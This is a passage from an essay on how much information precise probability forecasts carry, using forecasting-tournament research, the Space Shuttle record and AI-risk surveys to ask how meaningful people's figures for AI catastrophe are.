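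The test measures how close the forecasts are to 50%, where noise in the log-odds does the most damage. Someone who answered 50% to every question would get a width of about 0.98 and appear more finely tuned than Metaculus. So the ranking of the websites isn't evidence of whose digits mean more. Using the Brier score would take outcomes into account, but, as the same reader pointed out, noise can then improve forecasts that are worse than chance.

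### How much is the second digit worth?

Lewis says that rounding percentages to the nearest 10% loses half the information. He measures information in bits, each of which halves the number of possibilities. Identifying one of the 101 whole percentages from 0 to 100 takes about 6.7 bits, while identifying one of the eleven multiples of ten takes about 3.5. A reader of his post objected that someone who hears "roughly 20%" has learned most of what they would learn from 18% or 23%. Lewis agreed that the first half of the information is worth more, which he attributed to diminishing returns.

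The objection is stronger than that reply suggests, because 6.7 bits is the length of the message, not the amount of information it carries about the event. Whether an event will happen is at most one bit of information. If a calibrated forecaster's probabilities are spread evenly across the scale, her exact forecasts supply an average of 0.279 bits about the outcome. Sorting them into ten equal bins shortens the message by about half but reduces the information about the outcome by about 2%, to 0.273 bits.

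Lewis defends keeping the extra digits against the objection that a gain of 2% may not be worth the trouble. In Lewis's example, a programme officer must decide whether to recommend famine prevention in South Sudan. If the recommendation changes when a guess of 12% is rounded to 10%, a critic could say that it is too fragile to take seriously. Lewis answers that this fragility is a good reason to improve the guess. If the officer has no time to do so, 12% is still the better basis for a decision because it is slightly more accurate on average. Rounding to 10% also lowers the estimated risk by a sixth, and that error carries over into everything the officer calculates from it.

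His answer holds if 12% is a calibrated best guess. If the officer's digits are exaggerated, like those of the forecaster who sorts 60% of events correctly, the officer does better to move the estimate towards the average before using it. Keeping the extra digit does no harm in a calculation, but it can mislead people in conversation. Another reader pointed out that a man in a pub who hears "12.4%" will take the speaker for an expert. Lewis would keep the digit and also say how far the estimate might move with more thought, although he accepts that nobody needs this much detail about when a friend will be back from town.

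Rounding to tenths does much more harm when the probability is small. It turns both 1% and 4% into zero, which is useless to someone who needs to know whether a risk is above 1%.

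## Does the evidence cover probabilities as small as 1%?

Sorting forecasts into seven equal bins turns both 1% and 10% into 7%, the midpoint of the lowest bin, which runs from 0 to 14%. The overall losses that Friedman and colleagues found with seven bins are therefore poor evidence on whether forecasters can tell a 1% risk from a 10% risk. Even 11.3 bins, the average superforecaster's threshold, would put 1%, 2% and 5% in the same bin, which runs from 0 to about 9%.

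Bins of equal width in log-odds would make a better test. With seven such bins between 1% and 99%, the lowest two boundaries would be at about 4% and 12%, so 1% and 10% would fall in different bins. *Precision of sets of forecasts* also argues against measuring precision in percentage points. Friedman and colleagues kept bins of equal width in percentage points, but they also reported the effect of rounding only the forecasts in the lowest bin.

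### Rounding forecasts between 0 and 14%

The table shows how much scores changed when those forecasts all became 7%. A minus sign means that rounding improved the score.

| Group | Brier score, mean | Brier score, median | Logarithmic score, mean | Logarithmic score, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 3.4% | −0.5% | −1.1% | −7.5% |
| Superforecasters | 85.8% | 32.2% | 70.4% | 55.0% |

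Rounding lost superforecasters far more accuracy at the low end of the scale than anywhere else, though their mean loss of 70.4% is not statistically distinguishable from zero. For forecasters as a whole, rounding made the average Brier score worse but helped slightly on the median question. Under the logarithmic score, it helped on both the average and the median.

Overconfidence can explain this. The study counts a 99% forecast that something will happen as a 1% forecast that it won't, so the lowest bin contains everyone who was nearly certain either way. Suppose 100 people are nearly certain, some at 1% and some at 99%, and the event doesn't happen. Rounding worsens the Brier score of each person who said 1% by 0.005 and improves the score of each person who said 99% by 0.118. The group's average score therefore improves if at least five of the 100 said 99%, or at least four under the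 logarithmic score.

Rounding forecasts of 1% up to 7% makes them more accurate if the events happen more than about 4% of the time. If the events happen 8% of the time, rounding improves the Brier score by 6% and the logarithmic score by 26%. Good Judgment Project forecasters were overconfident by only about 3% overall, but their most confident forecasts were the most overconfident.

The logarithmic results also depend on how Friedman and colleagues avoided infinite penalties for wrong forecasts of 0% or 100%. They changed these forecasts to 1% and 99% before scoring them, which limits the penalty to 4.6 nats. With 0.1% and 99.9%, the penalty would have been 6.9 nats, and rounding would have saved those forecasters from a larger loss. The change also gives the same logarithmic score to someone who ruled an event out and someone who gave it a 1% chance.

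### Can superforecasters tell 1% from 10%?

Rounding a small forecast to 7% erases differences within the bin and usually raises the forecast. Raising it can cause a large loss even when all the forecasts in the bin were the same, so the superforecasters' large losses don't by themselves show that they can tell small probabilities apart.

If a forecaster says 1% for every question in the bin and 1% of the events happen, rounding worsens her Brier score by 38%, from 0.0099 to 0.0137. If another forecaster correctly divides his questions into equal groups at 1% and 10%, rounding worsens his score by only 4.6%, from 0.0500 to 0.0522. The percentage loss is about eight times larger for the first forecaster, even though she makes no distinctions between questions.

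Rounding to the average forecast in the bin would reveal the difference, because she would lose nothing and he would lose about 4%. Friedman and colleagues ran that check for the whole scale and their findings held, but their results for the lowest bin come from rounding to the midpoint. Those results show that superforecasters who gave forecasts close to zero were usually right to go well below 7%, but not how well superforecasters distinguish between risks inside the bin.

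Friedman went further in comments to the Early Warning Project, which assesses the risk of mass atrocities worldwide. The project's *When It Comes to Forecasting, Put a Number On It* quotes him as saying that forecasters generally gained most from precision at very small probabilities, and that they could reliably distinguish a 5% chance from a 2% chance. He was describing an early conference paper. The published results support the first statement for superforecasters, with the qualification about midpoints, but not for forecasters in general, who did better on the median question when their smallest probabilities were rounded. Testing the second statement with equal bins would take more than 20 bins, and the average superforecaster's threshold was about half that.

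### Small forecasts about events that weren't rare

A 2% forecast in the tournament usually concerned a different kind of event from a 2% risk of catastrophe. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, explain that the organisers chose questions about events to which experts gave a probability between 10% and 90%. The organisers avoided questions such as whether a nuclear war would kill more than 100 million people the next day, because almost everyone would get them right and nobody could show skill.

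Many forecasts nevertheless ended up near zero, often because time was running out. If a government has two weeks left to fall before a question closes and nothing is happening, 2% is an easy answer. Friedman and colleagues counted 109,240 forecasts, about 12% of the total, made in the last two weeks and within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. When they analysed the other forecasts by time horizon, they found similar returns to precision, so these easy cases don't explain the results for the whole scale. But recognising that an open question is nearly settled takes different knowledge from estimating the probability of a hazard that was always unlikely.

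Tetlock and colleagues were replying to Nassim Taleb, who writes about rare and extreme events, and his co-authors. Taleb's group had called superforecasting a "masquerade" that used tournaments to assess extreme risks. As Tetlock and colleagues describe the objection, slightly better forecasts of next year's temperature are worthless if the forecasters miss a 1-in-10,000 chance of a sudden 3°C rise. They answer that the tournaments were never meant to measure such risks, but concede that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefits of their methods to shrink towards zero as events become rarer. They add that neither side knows how rare an event must be before the methods stop helping, because nobody had tested it.

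They also object that their critics need small probabilities themselves. Taleb's group accepts that some warnings of disaster are frivolous, and the only way to dismiss one, such as the story that the Large Hadron Collider will destroy the world, is to judge it unlikely enough. That is a good reason to want better estimates of small probabilities, but it doesn't show that anyone can provide them.

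Their reply includes rough curves of forecasting skill that illustrate why rare events are harder to forecast. On these curves, a superforecaster who warns of half the events that happen also warns of 16% of those that don't. For an ordinary forecaster, the 16% rises to 31%. A superforecaster's warning is therefore about three times as likely if the event is coming as if it is not, and an ordinary forecaster's is about 1.6 times as likely.

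A superforecaster's warning raises the probability of an event from 50% to 76% if half of all such events happen, but only from 1% to 3% if 1% of them do. Raising it from 1% to 10% takes evidence that is 11 times as likely when the event is coming as when it isn't. A superforecaster on the same curve could provide that evidence by warning only when the signs were very strong, but would then miss about 14 out of every 15 events. An ordinary forecaster would miss almost all of them. This assumes that skill stays the same as events become rarer, which is more than Tetlock and colleagues claim.

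### How many events separate two small probabilities?

Suppose one forecaster gives each of a set of similar, unrelated events a 10% chance, and another gives each a 1% chance. Each event that happens multiplies the odds in favour of the 10% forecast by ten, because it was ten times as likely under that forecast. Each event that doesn't happen multiplies the odds in favour of the 1% forecast by only 1.1, because that outcome had a 99% chance under the 1% forecast and a 90% chance under the other.

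Taking logarithms lets us add up the evidence from each event. On average, an event adds as much evidence for the true frequency as a forecaster would lose under the logarithmic score by stating the rival figure instead. If the true frequency is 10% and the rival figure is 1%, the average is 0.1 × 2.303 − 0.9 × 0.0953 = 0.144 nats per event. Evidence of 20 to 1 is ln 20, or 2.996 nats, so reaching it takes about 2.996/0.144, or 21, events.

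| Figures to tell apart | True frequency | Nats per event | Events for 20-to-1 evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 10% | 50% | 0.511 | 6 |
| 10% and 1% | 10% | 0.144 | 21 |
| 10% and 1% | 1% | 0.071 | 42 |
| 5% and 2% | 5% | 0.016 | 184 |
| 5% and 2% | 2% | 0.012 | 247 |
| 1% and 0.1% | 1% | 0.014 | 213 |
| 1% and 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.007 | 445 |
| 12% and 10% | 12% | 0.002 | 1,425 |

Telling 10% from 1% takes far fewer events than telling 12% from 10%, so a record too short to check someone's second digit may still be long enough to check the order of magnitude. But each tenfold drop in probability requires about ten times as many events. When two estimates differ by a factor of ten and the higher one is true, the number of events needed is roughly 2.1 divided by the higher estimate, which is enough for about two of them to happen.

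These numbers are averages, and luck matters a great deal when the events are rare. If the true probability is 10%, none of the 21 events will happen 11% of the time, and the evidence would then favour the wrong figure, 1%, by about 7 to 1. If exactly one happens, the evidence favours 10% by only 1.5 to 1.

For some risks, we get only one comparable case a year. Distinguishing a 1% annual chance of a great-power war from a 0.1% chance would take about two centuries, and the world would have to stay similar enough for those years to be comparable. Tetlock and colleagues report the same worry from their critics, who say we may have to wait centuries to learn who is well calibrated about extreme risks.

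### Checking the calibration of small forecasts

Public forecasting websites collect far more questions than one person could answer, so researchers can check at least some small probabilities against outcomes. Suppose a website has 500 unrelated questions with forecasts of 1%. If the forecasts are calibrated, about five of the events should happen, though anything from one to ten would be unremarkable. If the true frequency were 10%, about 50 would happen, so a sample this size is large enough to reveal a tenfold error, but not to show reliably that the true frequency is 2% rather than 1%. Pooling all forecasts below 5% would supply more events, but a correct average for the pool wouldn't show that events forecast at 1% happened less often than those forecast at 4%.

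Good scores on ordinary questions don't guarantee good forecasts of small probabilities either. Merkle and Steyvers compared existing scoring rules that put most weight on forecasts at one end of the scale, including rules that heavily penalize a low forecast if the event happens. They suggest that these rules may suit forecasts of events like new wars, where missing an event is worse than a false alarm. The rankings of their ten forecasters under rules that stressed low probabilities could differ considerably from those under the Brier score. With only 21 questions, some of that difference may be luck, but it is still a reason to test people on small probabilities separately.

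In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity and about shorter-term developments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known when it appeared. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025.

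One such surprise proves little, since about one in every 44 events with a 2.3% chance should happen. The experts had given the outcome 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters had. They had also given higher probabilities to the results on three other AI tests. Multiplying the four ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but this is valid only if the results were independent. All four depended on how fast AI improved, so anyone who underestimated that would probably have given all of them too low a probability.

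Many of the other questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Partly for that reason, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. The fact that a series of events did not happen is also weak evidence of how unlikely each event was. For 30 unrelated events, this outcome is only 1.3 times as likely if each had a 0.1% chance of happening as it is if each had a 1% chance.

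People can underestimate or overestimate very small probabilities. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, which sets out plans for work after the 2022 tournament, says that people usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but overestimate its probability once someone asks them to think about it. The scale on which people answer also affects their estimates, including those about AI. A listener who hears "1%" therefore can't tell whether to adjust the figure up or down. The plans included testing better ways to elicit low probabilities, and the institute's later article still lists such methods as forthcoming.

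### The Space Shuttle

Sometimes the outcomes do settle an argument about orders of magnitude. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, which investigated the breakup of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. In his appendix to its report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 per flight, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

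The shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and NASA lost two, Challenger and Columbia. At the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of losing at least two was 39%. At the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000, it was about one in a million. Exactly two losses in 135 flights is roughly 260,000 times as likely under the engineers' estimate as under the managers'.

Almost none of this evidence was available before the first accident. The 24 successful flights before Challenger's last launch favoured the managers' estimate by only about 1.3 to 1. The loss on the 25th flight changed that to nearly 800 to 1 in favour of the engineers' estimate. Before then, anyone choosing between the two estimates had to look at where they came from. Feynman reported that a range safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights and found 121 failures, or about 1 in 25. Feynman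 thought mature rockets might fail about 1 time in 50, and that great care might get this below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

The engineers' figure was rough too. NASA's safety analysts later recalculated the risk using what they had learned about the shuttle's faults, and estimated it at about 1 in 10 for the early flights and about 1 in 90 by the end. If the analysts were right, the engineers had underestimated the early risk by a factor of ten and the managers by a factor of ten thousand. The flight record can't confirm the revision, because one loss in the first 25 flights is about equally likely whether the risk per flight was 1 in 10 or 1 in 100.

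So a rough estimate of a small probability can be far better than a rival estimate, even if it is wrong by a factor of ten. But people retell the shuttle case because the managers were so badly wrong, and one example doesn't show how often engineers' estimates are good. The engineers could also test the parts and study thousands of earlier rockets.

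## Do tournament results carry over to AI catastrophe?

The engineers who judged the shuttle's risk had thousands of earlier launches to learn from, but someone who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 10% has no earlier cases. The table shows other ways that doom figures differ from the forecasts in the rounding study.

| | Forecasts in the rounding study | Doom figures |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the outcome | 76 days on average | Often decades |
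| Outcomes to check against | 380 questions | None |
| Feedback | Forecasters learned the answers within months | None, and after an extinction nobody could score the forecasts |
| Wording | Precise enough for a judge to record what happened | Often loose, with no agreed definition or date |

Friedman and colleagues warn that their data "cannot describe the relationship between estimative precision and predictive accuracy" for forecasts several years ahead. The time horizon made little difference within their data, but a forecast made in 2026 for 2100 has a horizon more than 350 times as long as their average.

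Over long horizons, forecasters can also miscalculate how yearly risks accumulate, a mistake that hardly matters over 76 days. If a danger has the same chance f of striking each year, its chance of striking within T years is 1 − (1 − f)^T, so a risk of 1% a year comes to 63.4% over a century. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, expect less careful forecasters to add up the yearly chances and get 100%, or to average them and stay at 1%. If the risk is constant, a forecast of 10% by 2100 implies about 0.14% a year, and the forecaster may never have considered whether they believe that figure.

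It is hard to make a vague forecasting question precise without changing what it measures. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the 2024 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, discusses a Metaculus question on whether AI would match human intelligence before 2040. More than 1,300 forecasters had put the chance at 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the figure, but only because the question defines intelligence by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They think results on such exams are a poor guide to AI's effect on jobs, let alone on human survival. The grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy found the opposite problem in past long-range forecasts, which were often too imprecise to grade.

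A doom figure also depends on how people respond to the danger. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out that if we would probably spot and deflect a large asteroid, the chance that one kills us is small, but we still need to watch for them. Astronomers can estimate how often asteroids hit without accounting for human action. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development. So two people who agree about the technology can give very different figures if one expects more precautions.

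### The case against using the estimates in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government that restricts people's freedom, for instance by limiting the open release of AI models, owes those people a justification they could reasonably accept. They think a forecaster could justify a probability from past cases, a theory or personal judgement, but that none of these can justify a probability of human extinction from AI. They don't object to academics making such forecasts, and they think the forecasts may help companies.

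Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. Choosing a different comparison group, or reference class, might change the estimate by 20%, which is a small enough difference for insurance. For AI extinction, people have used animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is evidence of whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

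They accept that no event has a single correct reference class and that the problem is one of degree. They quote Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who led the research on superforecasters, on whether Greece would leave the euro. A Greek exit looked unique in 2015, but a forecaster could treat it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Forecasters can likewise try several reference classes for AI and see how much the answers differ. This is sensible, but when the answers range from almost zero to 50%, it does very little to narrow the estimate.

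A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. Attempts to build a similar theory for AI start from guesses, such as that a human-level system needs about as many computations as a brain, and they don't address loss of control.

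The Cosmos Institute essay makes a similar complaint by comparing AI with COVID. Epidemiologists could estimate the infection fatality rate from measured hospitalisation rates and the severity of cases. AI researchers can measure how often a model deceives people in a laboratory, but getting from that to a "15% chance of extinction" takes a series of judgements about things that have never happened.

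The tournament forecasters mostly had no theory of this kind either. According to Friedman and colleagues, the agency that set the questions did not try to choose ones that suited statistical or game-theoretic models, and the forecasters' judgement was informative anyway. We know this because their forecasts could be compared with what happened, and we have no such comparison for forecasts of extinction caused by AI.

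Averaging many people's estimates removes only their independent errors, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that errors about AI are independent. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting, and in some circles giving a high estimate shows commitment to the cause.

All of these biases would push the estimates up. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that other biases could push the estimates down, but they leave them out because they think people who want to restrict freedom carry the burden of proof. That may be a good rule for politics, but it doesn't help determine whether 10% is too high or too low.

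Another reader objected that uncertainty about the risk weakens the case against restricting AI as well as the case for it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and it's hard to see how they could know this if nobody can estimate that risk. Friedman and colleagues argue more generally, in the context of foreign policy, that nobody can coherently support a high-stakes decision without believing that its chance of success is high enough to make the decision worthwhile. A government that refuses to put a number on AI risk still has to decide whether to restrict AI, and leaving it unrestricted makes sense only if the danger is small enough or the restrictions wouldn't help.

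This reply doesn't make anyone's estimate more accurate. It is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal to prefer policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader would add that the policies should also do good if the risk is high.

### Can a track record show who overestimates rare risks?

Track records don't help either, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, because overestimating tiny risks barely worsens a forecaster's score. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. F always gives the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%. Each would have to answer on the order of a hundred million questions for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better logarithmic score, or a trillion for the better Brier score. They conclude that nobody could detect such a bias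 in practice.

The numbers are so large because F and G answer different questions, and because only one question in a hundred has a probability low enough for G's habit to matter. If both answer the same questions, and we compare them only on those with a true probability below 1%, about 1,500 questions are enough to give F a 95% chance of winning under the logarithmic score. Larger exaggerations take fewer questions to detect. If someone says 1% for each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million, and none of them happens, the evidence favours the lower figure by 20 to 1.

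Passing such a test wouldn't show that someone was good at judging the risk of human extinction from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without giving any evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody would believe the forecaster, because a good record on elections is no reason to trust a prediction about aliens.

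They also suspect that scoring rules encourage high estimates. The logarithmic score penalizes a wrong forecast of 0 so heavily that the safe choice is the upper end of the plausible range. But a high estimate needn't be an exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk could be 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10%, and thinks each is equally likely. Her best forecast under either scoring rule is the average, 2.8%, which is her honest probability that the event will happen even though it is higher than three of the four values.

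### Does the evidence point to any particular number?

According to an argument from 2026, the problem lies in the evidence, so even a flawless reasoner with unlimited computing power would face it. A probability is "canonical" if all reasonable scientific frameworks give roughly the same value from the available evidence. The chance of a large asteroid impact is canonical because astronomers agree on how orbits work, and new observations move all their estimates towards the same value. People disagree about the mechanism that would cause an AI catastrophe, so its probability is not canonical.

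Suppose one theory of advanced AI implies a 50% chance of catastrophe and another implies 1%, but both predict equally well that AI would improve and humanity would survive until now. That evidence doesn't change the odds between the theories. Someone who starts out 90% confident in the first theory will put the risk at 45%, someone who starts out 10% confident in it will put the risk at 6%, and another uneventful year will change neither figure. Some evidence may even move their estimates further apart. If an AI system discovers many unknown software flaws, the first person may see a new weapon and the second a better way to repair software.

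Some people also count any permanent loss of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe. No finite period of history can prove that a loss is permanent, because people might recover later. Anyone estimating the probability has to decide how long a loss must last to count as permanent, and two people who choose different periods are estimating different things. A question about extinction by a stated year avoids this problem.

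Critics can attack the assumption that rival theories fit the evidence equally well. Arguments about AI risk rely on claims about algorithms, economics and politics, and everyday evidence bears on many of these claims. Similarly, aliens who had never seen a meteor strike could still use physics to work out what a moon-sized meteor would do to their planet. Defenders of the assumption can reply that the aliens would all accept the same physics, while people who disagree about AI have no shared theory to apply.

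Even if the assumption is right, it shows only that the evidence doesn't require everyone to reach the same estimate. Reasonable political theories would also have implied different answers to many of the 380 tournament questions, yet the forecasters did far better than if they had answered 50% every time. One person's way of thinking about AI may be much better than another's, but we don't have a run of outcomes to show whose is better.

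The two sides could agree beforehand on what certain observations would mean. Seeing ten unrelated observations, each twice as likely under the first theory as under the second, would multiply the odds of the first theory by 1,024. The person who began 10% confident in that theory would become 99% confident. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried something like this with 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for the questions, answerable by 2030, whose answers would be likely to change their minds the most.

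### Forecasts over 25 years

Some evidence suggests that people can forecast decades ahead. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked specialists and well-informed generalists how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. The last forecasts came due in 2022.

*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) measures discrimination as roughly the chance that forecasters gave a higher probability to a country that went nuclear than to one that did not. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1.

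| Topic and group | 5-year forecasts | 25-year forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons, generalists | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Borders, both groups | 0.86 | 0.75 |

If a government had acted whenever a specialist's five-year forecast reached 30%, it would have acted on 82% of the countries that went nuclear and only 4% of the others. The specialists' average 25-year forecasts were 75% for India, 72% for North Korea and 71% for Pakistan, all of which later declared themselves nuclear powers. The generalists gave each a little over 50%, and both groups gave Iran around 50%.

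These results show that some forecasts over decades have value, but they show less about small probabilities. The measure depends only on the order of the forecasts, so a specialist who halved every number would get the same score. The specialists gave an average of about 4% to the 18 countries other than Iran, Iraq and the three that went nuclear, and none of those 18 went nuclear. If the cases were independent, that outcome would be only about twice as likely with true probabilities of 0.4% as with 4%. The study therefore can't show whether the specialists' small numbers were right to within a factor of ten.

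Tetlock and colleagues also chose topics that forecasters had a fair chance of predicting. Nuclear status and borders change slowly, and researchers already knew something about why they change. The samples were small, the forecasters had little time, and the authors describe the probability scale as flawed. Luck also helped the specialists. Tetlock and colleagues say the specialists' advantage would have vanished if Iran had built a bomb and its neighbours had followed.

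The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested that the two topics differ because expertise helps most when events follow causes regular enough for a specialist to learn but not so obvious that everyone knows them. To build a bomb, a country needs the technology, the money and leaders who want one, and specialists could study the countries that had already done it. Borders change for all sorts of local reasons. AI catastrophe seems more like border changes, and expertise may help even less with it, since specialists don't agree on what would cause it and have no past cases to study.

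### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The closest thing to a forecasting tournament about AI catastrophe is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran with superforecasters and experts from June to October 2022. It covered nuclear, biological, climate and AI risks. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was to bring subject experts and skilled forecasters together, pay them for accuracy, and let them argue until they converged.

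Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes, so the institute also paid participants for predicting each other's answers. In earlier research on COVID policies, this method, called reciprocal scoring, produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor object that it works only if more effort brings participants closer to the truth and there is no easier way for them to guess each other's answers. Now that the XPT's medians are public, participants in a future tournament could simply repeat them.

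The participants continued to disagree. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while three-quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants, although they could earn money for persuading others.

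Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be proved wrong in public. In support, they found that the participants most convinced of AI risk gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated other people's long-range forecasts.

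Another explanation, from the 2026 argument about canonical probabilities, is that the groups lacked useful evidence. A reader of the institute's announcement pointed to a finding that the participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. If both sides expect the next few years to go the same way, those years can't settle their disagreement, even if everyone is open-minded. The XPT can't show whether bias or a lack of useful evidence did more to keep the groups apart.

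The same reader noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Another commenter noted that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement worry about AI. The gap between the medians may therefore partly reflect who took part.

### Were the more accurate forecasters more worried?

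In 2025 the institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which scored forecasts on the 38 questions with known answers. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, and chance could explain it. Educated members of the public did far worse, 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

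Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that anyone who trusts the XPT figures should trust the superforecasters' over the AI experts', because past research favoured trained forecasters over specialists. The follow-up doesn't support this. On four measures of AI progress, including the mathematics olympiad, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, while experts gave them 24.6%.

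The experts could still be wrong about extinction. On climate technology, experts were less accurate than the superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both fields, which helped their accuracy on AI and hurt it on climate. This pattern fits Narayanan and Kapoor's suspicion that people enter a field because they expect great things from it.

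The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. But both groups underestimated AI progress, and taking a median can't correct a mistake that most forecasters share.

The institute checked whether the more accurate participants gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so near-term accuracy gave no reason to prefer either the 3% or the 0.38% estimate. But this is only weak evidence that skill is unrelated to those estimates. Accuracy was measured on 38 questions, several of them about the same burst of AI progress, so it is a noisy measure of a person's skill, and noise pulls correlations towards zero.

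People who were good at predicting other participants' forecasts gave lower estimates of every extinction risk. This may reflect how the measure works more than how large the risks are. Karger and colleagues found that people with extreme views about AI tended to overestimate how many others shared those views, which lowers their score whether or not they are right about AI.

The next large group of answers is due in 2030. One question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1. Either answer will concern how fast AI develops, and people who agree about that can still disagree about whether it will kill everyone.

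### Which findings carry over?

The loss of information from vague forecasts carries over to AI catastrophe. Rounding loses information whenever forecasters can distinguish the probabilities it merges, regardless of the subject or how distant the event is. If the AI experts and the superforecasters had all called extinction from AI "very unlikely", nobody would have learned that their medians differed by a factor of eight. If either group can judge this risk at all, the phrase would also have hidden some of what that group knew.

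The tournaments don't show whether either group can judge the risk of AI catastrophe. The volunteers in the rounding study showed that their estimates carried information by getting hundreds of answers right, and the nuclear specialists did so by picking out three countries years in advance. Nobody has done anything comparable for AI catastrophe. The superforecasters' record doesn't make up for this, since they lost their advantage over specialists on the XPT's questions about AI and climate technology a few years ahead.

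## How much signal is in the AI doom figures people give?

We can check whether people give the same doom figure when asked again, even though nobody can check the figure against what happens. If someone would answer 5% on Monday and 20% on Tuesday without learning anything in between, a listener shouldn't read much into the difference between 5% and 20%. A steady answer can still be wrong, so repeatability only sets an upper limit on how much information a figure could contain.

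### Does the same person give the same figure twice?

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano published a set of estimates in 2023 and warned that he gives different numbers on different days. He might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. Sometimes the number changes because he has considered new evidence, but usually it changes because it is an imprecise expression of a shifting belief. He asked readers to treat his percentages as having half a significant figure.

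Those three answers correspond to odds of about 1 to 1, 2 to 1 and 1 to 2, so his odds vary by a factor of two in either direction. If someone whose usual answer is 10% were equally changeable, their answers would range from about 5% to 18%. Christiano gave his numbers as an illustration, not as measurements, and other people's answers may vary more or less than his. One reader suggested that he estimate the spread of his daily answers and report the average. If the daily errors were independent, averaging ten answers would remove about two-thirds of the noise.

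Some people have two conflicting figures for the risk of doom. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* gives probabilities to eleven claims that would each defeat the case for doom, and calculates a risk of about 37.5%. It then lowers this to 17.42% because the first figure seemed far too high. The gap of about 20 percentage points is roughly 2,000 times the 0.01-point precision of the final figure. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a similar conflict between his arguments and his gut, which is more sceptical about doom. He now gives his gut less weight than he once did, and such a change can raise a person's figure without any new evidence about AI.

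Little data exists on whether people give the same figure when asked twice. Few participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament changed their minds over several months, which suggests that their answers didn't vary at random, although they may have repeated earlier answers to be consistent. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times, but each survey had a new sample, so the results show only how stable the group's answers are overall.

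AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that researchers' median estimate of the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad was 5% in 2016, and 5% or 10% in 2022 and 2023, depending on the question. Their forecast of when machines could outperform humans at every task changed much more. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, found that it moved from 2060 to 2047 between 2022 and 2023. Either researchers saw no connection between that date and the danger, or the median doom figure was too coarse to show the change.

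### Different questions under one name

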